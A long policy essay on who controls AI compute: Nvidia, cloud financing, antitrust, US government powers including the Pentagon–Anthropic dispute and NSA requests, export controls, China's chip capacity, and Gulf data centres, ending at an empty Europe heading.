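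Nvidia has a different kind of power, because it decides who gets its chips when it can't supply everyone. In 2024 Larry Ellison told investors that he and Elon Musk had taken Jensen Huang to dinner and begged him for GPUs. Nvidia can also help customers pay. It backed OpenAI's lease in Ohio, and in 2025 it agreed to buy cloud capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. In November 2026 it joined AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Anthropic (2026). Much of that money will presumably return to these companies as payment for chips and cloud services.

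Nvidia could favour one developer and make it the leader, but it has good reasons not to. A customer that used most of the world's compute could demand lower prices or design its own chips, as Google has. Nvidia does better with many buyers competing for its products, which may be why it has supported smaller cloud companies. Nvidia could instead keep its chips and run its own agents, but it would need data centres and a leading model, and its customers would rush to buy Google's TPUs.

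### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of production and the market wants a quantity Q, then splitting production between two companies always costs more:

$$C(Q) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2), \qquad Q = Q_1 + Q_2$$

A railway is the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second track beside the first would mostly be a waste. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable AI models also tend toward natural monopoly, because training one costs so much more than serving another customer.

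In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training costs little compared with the size of the market. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train, while OpenAI spent around $5 billion a year on inference and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. They add that competitors can soon match an older model for much less.

They also doubt that AI has the network effects that helped Facebook, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. AI developers now improve their models mainly by setting them problems with answers that a computer can check, so having more users doesn't help much. Many customers will also pay for both Claude and ChatGPT, because they find each better for different jobs.

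Their cost comparison leaves out research. OpenAI probably spent more than 60% of its 2025 revenue on cloud computing for research, about half of its $16.3 billion cloud bill that year. A newcomer can copy some of OpenAI's discoveries, but one that wants the best model has to pay for much of its own research.

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models, and agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies (markets with only a few sellers). Renting out compute doesn't look like a natural monopoly, because a company's tenth gigawatt costs about as much as its first, and may cost more if the best sites are taken. Designing and manufacturing advanced chips are closer to natural monopolies,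 because a company has to spend billions before it sells anything.

Competition between developers could also reduce their profits without reducing their control of compute. Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue but keep only 1% of it as profit. Each would still spend $9.9 trillion a year, much of it on chips and energy, and decide what its agents did.

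### What competition law could stop

American law allows a company to hold a monopoly that it won with a better product. To rule against the company, a court has to find that it used unfair means to gain or keep the monopoly. Companies are also mostly free to choose their customers, so a cloud company could usually refuse to sell more compute to a rival developer. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* proposes changing the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, and limiting the deals that suppliers can make with developers.

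Regulators can act faster against mergers. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up two months later. If Google tried to buy Anthropic, or Microsoft tried to buy OpenAI, either company would probably face a similar lawsuit.

Cases against existing monopolies take much longer. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024, and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. Over those five years, two developers growing as fast as those in Epoch AI's illustration would have increased their combined share of the world's compute from 20% to more than 80%. So far, regulators have little to act on. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank sceptical of antitrust intervention, argues that years of investigations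 haven't revealed lasting market power in AI.

### Would investors pay for it?

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres while earning less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that investors then lent nearly $50 billion for the project. About $34.5 billion of this was for TPUs, and Broadcom guaranteed most of it. Investors charged 5.75% interest on $24 billion with the guarantee and 8.5% on another $4.5 billion without it, partly because the lenders without a guarantee would be repaid last.

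The other $15.2 billion paid for five data-centre sites, where Google offered similar protection in case Fluidstack failed to pay its rent. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the leading developers' compute from growing in the near term.

The Information instead calls capital the main bottleneck, citing Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost $50 billion. It drew on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that can't borrow as cheaply as Google. Both views may be right about different companies. If the leaders can raise money more easily, a shortage of capital will tend to increase their share of compute.

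Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 showed how much money a leading AI company could raise. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and the $26 billion from its suppliers. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so the new shares made up only about 8% of it. Even so, at $50 billion per gigawatt, the combined proceeds would build little more than 2 gigawatts. If Anthropic's compute spending keeps quadrupling each year from its current annual rate of nearly $40 billion, the proceeds would cover about 14 months.

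A developer trying to get most of the world's compute would need many times more than Anthropic has, and would probably get less help than Anthropic has had. Google guarantees rent for Anthropic's sites because it profits from selling TPUs. Google would have less reason to do so if Anthropic were taking most of Gemini's customers.

Investors may also become less willing to fund AI. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, partly over doubts about returns on AI spending, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Anthropic, a leading developer, still completed the largest share sale on record two weeks after that drop. A deeper fall would probably hurt smaller cloud companies first, and Google or Microsoft could then buy their data centres cheaply.

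## Could the US government take control of the compute?

A company that bought most of the world's compute would still need a government to recognise and protect its ownership. For most leading compute, that government is the United States. The five hyperscalers that own most of it are US companies, and so are OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. American courts enforce these companies' contracts, officials approve their gas plants and license their chip exports, and police or soldiers could close most of their largest sites within a day.

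Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company is less likely than a government project to end up dominating everyone else, because the company's government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. This argument assumes that officials notice in time. They might also lack the legal authority to take over the company, because American law gives a president many ways to interfere with a data centre but no clear power to take control of one.

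### Orders, licences and shares

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most obvious tool. For national defence, it lets the president make companies fill government orders before anyone else's, and lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for 200,000 H100-equivalents of cloud capacity, Oracle or Google would probably have to supply it, even if OpenAI or DeepMind then had to wait. The company would still own the chips, and the government would pay to use them.

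Rules under the Defense Production Act let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The government could therefore use the act more easily to rent chips than to make a developer build a model it doesn't offer. The government can also use the act to force companies to disclose information, as Biden did in 2023 when he made them report very large training runs and the location and size of their biggest computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

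Emergency laws fit data centres less well. The Communications Act lets a president who proclaims a war, or the threat of one, take control of facilities for "wire communication", with compensation for their owners. Congress wrote this with telephones and telegraphs in mind, and no court has decided whether it covers data centres. The main law on economic emergencies applies to property in which foreigners have an interest, so it might cover a data centre with Japanese or Gulf investors, but probably not one that Google owns outright.

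Export licences can give officials more influence than the law seems to allow. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Export law forbids charging a fee for a licence application, but the companies would have lost the sales if they had refused.

The government can also become a shareholder. In 2025 it took about 10% of Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto some decisions, such as moving the headquarters. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes Trump's plan to discuss similar stakes in AI companies and OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake. An ordinary stake of that size would bring the government money but little control, while a golden share could let a president block the sale of a data centre even if the government owned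 none of its chips.

### The railways and the steel mills

The US government has taken over whole industries before. In late 1917 freight was piling up on the way to Atlantic ports, and the railway companies couldn't coordinate well enough to clear it. A 1916 law let the president take control of transport in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used it to take over the railways on 28 December 1917, and the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran them as one system. The owners still owned the railways and received rent based on their average income over three earlier years. The government gave the railways back in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them.

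In April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills without a law authorizing it. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 2 June that he had no power to do so, and Truman returned the mills that day.

Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes, and decided against it. A president who seized data centres today would be closer to Truman's position than to Wilson's, unless a court read one of the older laws very broadly.

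Even an illegal seizure of compute could have permanent effects. Truman could give the mills back after eight weeks much as they were, but officials who held a developer's servers for that long could copy the weights of its best model, and a court would have trouble making sure they had deleted every copy.

A lawful seizure would be expensive but affordable. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. The Abilene data center cost about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, all the compute the hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025 would have cost about $430 billion, a little under half of a year's US military spending. The owners would probably ask for more, since chips are scarce and many are rented out under long contracts.

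### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In 2026 the Trump administration mostly pressured AI companies without trying to seize anything. Its biggest public fight was with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't address what AI could do in mass surveillance.

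On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

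The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have cut off the company's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the ban would have required them to stop renting chips to Anthropic, but all three kept supplying it.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
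|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | a defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | for Anthropic, 27 August | for the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Main reasoning | officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm |
| Ban on all business with contractors | unlawful | not the issue in this case |

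The California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its own model. She also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat.

The appeals court applied a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels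 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for the Pentagon. Thayer argues that Anthropic was free to criticise the government or turn down its business, but that an army can't base its plans on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable reason to choose another supplier, which even Judge Lin said the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to ban Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic for unrelated work.

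The appeals ruling could affect owners of compute as well as developers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the precedent troubling because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk. If Microsoft withdrew services from an American agency over mass surveillance, as it did from an Israeli military unit, the Pentagon could perhaps use the ruling to exclude the company from its supply chain.

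So far the Pentagon has removed a supplier but hasn't got the unrestricted Claude it asked for. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars as other customers cancelled, but its sales grew so fast that it could afford to refuse. A smaller company that relied on federal contracts might have given in.

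### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, may have achieved more by asking. During 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and told the government. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They don't affect "post-quantum" encryption, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers.

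*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies haven't broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute. If they are right, whoever decides what a large data centre works on also decides whether to use it to try to break the encryption.

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but couldn't establish whether all the companies complied. The companies' joint statement announced no pause. They have restricted access to the research and sped up their own move to post-quantum encryption (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for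 new security to 2027*). The NSA has since disputed the accounts of a pause and denied that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The NSA would have had trouble ordering a pause. The government can classify what it produces or pays for, and it can put a secrecy order on a patent application. But except for nuclear weapons, no general law lets it classify research that a company funds itself. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. The government withdrew the order after a public outcry, and the NSA began asking cryptographers to show it their papers voluntarily.

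VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The report doesn't name the models or the officials, so readers can't easily judge how often this happens or whether a company could refuse. If the report is accurate, the executive branch already helps decide which models reach customers, and Congress and the courts have had little chance to examine how it uses that power.

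### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose job includes overseeing the NSA. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which brings competition cases, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying Anthropic's blacklisting (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

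The group is meant to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States ahead, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It can't give itself new legal powers, but its members' departments already control many things AI companies want or fear, so the group could make it easier to bargain with a company over all of them at once. A week earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, which suggests Trump preferred agreements to new rules.

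### One national project or several companies

Some people want the government to go much further and run a single project to build the most advanced AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. At the end of 2025, merging the five American developers with the most compute would have given such a project about three and a half times as much as OpenAI had alone.

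A single project could concentrate its security staff on one set of weights, and it wouldn't have to rush to release a model before an American competitor. It might also have more legitimacy. *AGI and World Government* points out that companies' governance wasn't designed for political power. If a private company built AI that could outmatch every army, that AI would by default answer to the chief executive, or at best to a board and the largest shareholders. Voters can at least replace a government. The paper also predicts that the government would take over such a company, so it would be better to plan the project than to set one up in a hurry.

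Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by contrast, describes the overall case as very unclear, but its tentative guess is that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because *AGI and World Government* considers only the possibility that the first successful project becomes so powerful that it effectively governs the world, and it favours having several democratic governments share control.

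Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes even a milder form of government control. He argues that people have made the same case for central management, and sometimes public ownership, in every major technological revolution. His argument is a fair warning against assuming AI is special, but earlier technologies couldn't replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

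The Pentagon dispute is some evidence about how a single national project would work. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. Anthropic could refuse and stay in business because it had other customers and its own suppliers. Researchers inside a national project could resign, but they couldn't take the compute or the model with them, and no other American project would have enough compute or a good enough model to compete. Better security might be worth losing a developer that can refuse the government if Congress and the courts could still see what the project was doing, but secrecy would be one of the main reasons for creating it.

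### The government's need for companies

The US government owns very little AI compute. El Capitan, a government machine, was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2025. It has about 44,500 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, which gives it about 4% of the capacity of the Abilene data center. Agencies rent compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle for most other large jobs.

The government also needs the companies' models. At the February meeting where he threatened Anthropic, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon then allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude and kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban. By August, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

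Anthropic can't switch off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon runs, or see what they are doing, but it can decline to supply the next version. The appeals court's majority observed that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". If models improve as fast as they did in 2026, an agency with last year's model could soon be well behind a rival, so a developer can put pressure on the government just by withholding the new one.

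### Who would win

Suppose a president ordered Google to hand over a data centre full of TPUs, and Google refused. Federal officers could enter the site that day and cut the power. Google would go to court and might win quickly, since a judge ruled against Truman three weeks after he seized the steel mills in 1952. The officers would have the chips but not the passwords or the people who knew how to run them. Most railway managers in 1917 and steel managers in 1952 stayed at work under government control. But Google's engineers could resign, because the Constitution bans forced labour, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over a much smaller matter.

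So the government would find it much easier to stop a company's agents than to put them to work for itself. This could change once agents can run a data centre without many engineers. A president who had seized both the site and the model's weights would then need far less cooperation.

War would also strengthen the government's position. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the blacklisting of Anthropic while the case continued, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. After a serious attack or an AI disaster, Congress could pass a law like the one Wilson used, and the companies would probably lose if they challenged it in court. In peacetime a president has good reasons to bargain instead. Seizing Google's data centres would frighten investors in every other AI company, and many voters' pensions depend on those companies' shares.

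### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They are unlikely to pass a law that lets Trump seize data centres. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects them to investigate AI through hearings and subpoenas, which don't need the president's signature. For example, they could ask what the NSA has done about unreleased models and make the companies hand over the correspondence.

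Limiting the president's powers would be harder, because Trump could veto a bill and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him.

Congress has more influence over bills that the president needs. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, so Democrats could insist that the renewal bar officials from using it to remove a model's safety restrictions. They could attach a similar limit on supply chain labels to the annual defence bill. Trump might still veto either bill, but he would risk losing the powers or money it provides.

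Democrats may not want to weaken the government's powers permanently, though. Some people on the left want to nationalise the AI companies, and many more want to regulate them strictly. If one party wins the presidency and Congress in 2028, it could pass a law authorising a takeover, which Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills.

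## Could other countries gain enough compute to compete?

The US government can influence so much of the world's compute partly because most of it is in the United States. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the country had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, and China had 15%. But an American company can own a chip in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company, so a country's share depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user.

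| | AI compute located there, 2025 | AI chips its companies owned, end of 2025 | All data-centre capacity, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 75% | over 70% | 56 gigawatts |
| China | 15% | just over 5% | over 24 gigawatts |
| Europe | about 5% | no estimate | about 14 gigawatts, with the Middle East and Africa |
| Rest of Asia and the Pacific | no estimate | no estimate | about 15 gigawatts |

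The European share comes from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data centres of every kind, so the last column is a better measure of buildings and power than of AI chips. China's two percentages differ partly because one covers clusters that researchers could identify and the other chip sales.

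Chinese companies also use compute that neither percentage fully counts. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad add up to 4.6 million H100-equivalents. It expects 8.8 million in 2027. If the world total reaches 40–60 million by the end of 2026, China would have access to roughly a tenth of it. That is slightly less than OpenAI alone would have if its compute tripled during the year.

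### The supply chain and who can restrict it

American companies design most AI chips. TSMC prints the designs onto silicon wafers in Taiwan, using machines from several countries. The hardest machines to replace are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Other factories stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side in one package, and server makers build the packages into racks.

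| Step | Main companies | Governments that can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Refining rare earths and other materials | Chinese refiners | China |
| Chip-making machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials (US) | Netherlands, Japan, US |
| Making and packaging processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan, US |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | South Korea, US |
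| Designing chips | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google (US) | US |

The United States can restrict chip production abroad because its export law covers foreign products made with American technology. It used this law in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer. The Dutch government also restricts ASML's exports, but the light source in ASML's EUV machines comes from San Diego, so even with Dutch approval, ASML would struggle to sell one to a country that the United States wanted to exclude.

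China has some power of its own over the supply chain. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which are used in magnets and chip-making equipment. In a truce that autumn, China suspended some of its restrictions, and the United States suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. China claims the island, which has frequent earthquakes and imports nearly all its fuel. TSMC's Arizona factory made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but TSMC still had to package them in Taiwan at the time. Samsung and Intel can make advanced processors too, but moving a design to a different manufacturer usually takes more than a year.

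If a blockade stopped TSMC's exports, existing data centres would keep running and their owners would keep their lead. Anyone relying on next year's chips would be in trouble, including developers that had promised to pay rent on unfinished sites. China would lose less than the United States because more of its new chips come from its own factories. Even so, Huawei probably couldn't produce as much compute as the United States already has until the early 2030s.

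### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and the machines that make them. The first rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered such chips a year later and extended the controls to dozens of other countries from which buyers might pass chips on. The department added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024.

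In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, while most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

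The administration had meanwhile relaxed its limits on selling chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. A seller could ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as to American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Actual sales have probably been much smaller, since Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licences existed.

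The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented compute. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

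The same rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but makes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Microsoft can therefore get advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers have supplied China with many chips, though not enough to change the balance. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought in over 100,000 A100s and H100s in 2024. It also cites reports of smuggled shipments worth billions of dollars in 2025. Chinese companies would need millions more chips to approach the American total.

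The most damaging case so far involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. The Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, so enforcement seems to depend partly on relations between the two governments.

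Renting was mostly legal until the November rule. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* describes Chinese companies training models in South-East Asia and running them at home, since weaker chips are good enough for running them. In July a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Nscale, the British cloud company that supplies Microsoft and Anthropic, has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Under one of them, Tencent will use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, or 20 times the new threshold.

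The controls have reduced the amount of compute China can get. Its share of the world's AI chips has fallen, and black-market prices for Nvidia's B300 surged in 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The controls have done less to hold back Chinese models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the best of these are only about six and a half months behind American ones. Some critics say the controls have backfired by pushing Chinese developers towards Huawei. They may prove right in the long run, but Huawei is still far behind.

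### China's electricity and Huawei's chips

China has plenty of electricity, which American developers are short of. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and Yew and Wen think that building new power sources could help it narrow the gap in AI (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, and that China's grid companies plan to invest over $746 billion between 2026 and 2030.

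Huawei's data-centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and looked for moving fans to tell which buildings were running. They put its compute at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That central estimate was about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the world's largest site, which has grown since. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the Horinger campus's power and cost, which can be compared with those of the Abilene site.

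| | Horinger | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1.02 million |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 824 megawatts |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,240 |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $79,000 | about $31,000 |

Horinger needs about 2.6 times as much power as Abilene for the same rated speed. China can afford that, since electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Paying 2.6 times as much for the site and its chips is a bigger problem, but the biggest is that Huawei can't make enough chips at any price.

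Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia produces the equivalent of 23 million. Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on HBM that Chinese firms smuggled in or stockpiled before the 2024 export controls. The stockpile will probably run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might produce around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output.

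More memory would only partly close the gap, because Nvidia's chips are also improving faster than Huawei's. Without EUV machines, China's chipmakers can't print transistors as densely as TSMC can. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could give it in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is a lot of compute by today's standards but less than Nvidia is making in 2026.

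These forecasts may somewhat underestimate China's computing power. They leave out chips from other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba. Running agents also often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. By that measure, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's.

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's chips shows both progress and limits. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on its chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. TechNode reported that by December 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Hart describes a plan for DeepSeek to install 160,000 chips of one Ascend 950 version in Inner Mongolia. They would provide as much computing power as about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger, but would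 take up half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production of that version this year.

China is unlikely to match American compute this decade unless the United States lifts its export controls or something stops TSMC from making chips. But a government doesn't need the most compute to automate its own police and ministries. If half of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents ran agents as efficiently as OpenAI's chips might, they could do as many hours of work as roughly 2 to 10 million people.

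Other countries can't easily turn to China for chips. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have energy, land and money to invest, but they get their best chips from the United States. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The local company G42 agreed to build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, Humain, that month and later planned a 500-megawatt data centre with Musk's xAI.

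American officials decide how fast these projects can grow. Reuters reported in 2025 that the UAE might import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with four fifths going to American companies and the rest to G42. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. That many GB300s have about as much computing power as 88,000 H100s, slightly more than Horinger has. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy the US government.

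Either Gulf government could seize the data centres on its territory, but the chips would age quickly, it would have no legal way to replace them, and it would have angered the country it relies on for defence. The Gulf states earn rent from hosting, and their investment funds have bought shares in American AI developers. If income moves to the owners of AI, those shares may be worth more to the Gulf states than the data centres, though owning them brings little control over what the agents do.

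### Europe

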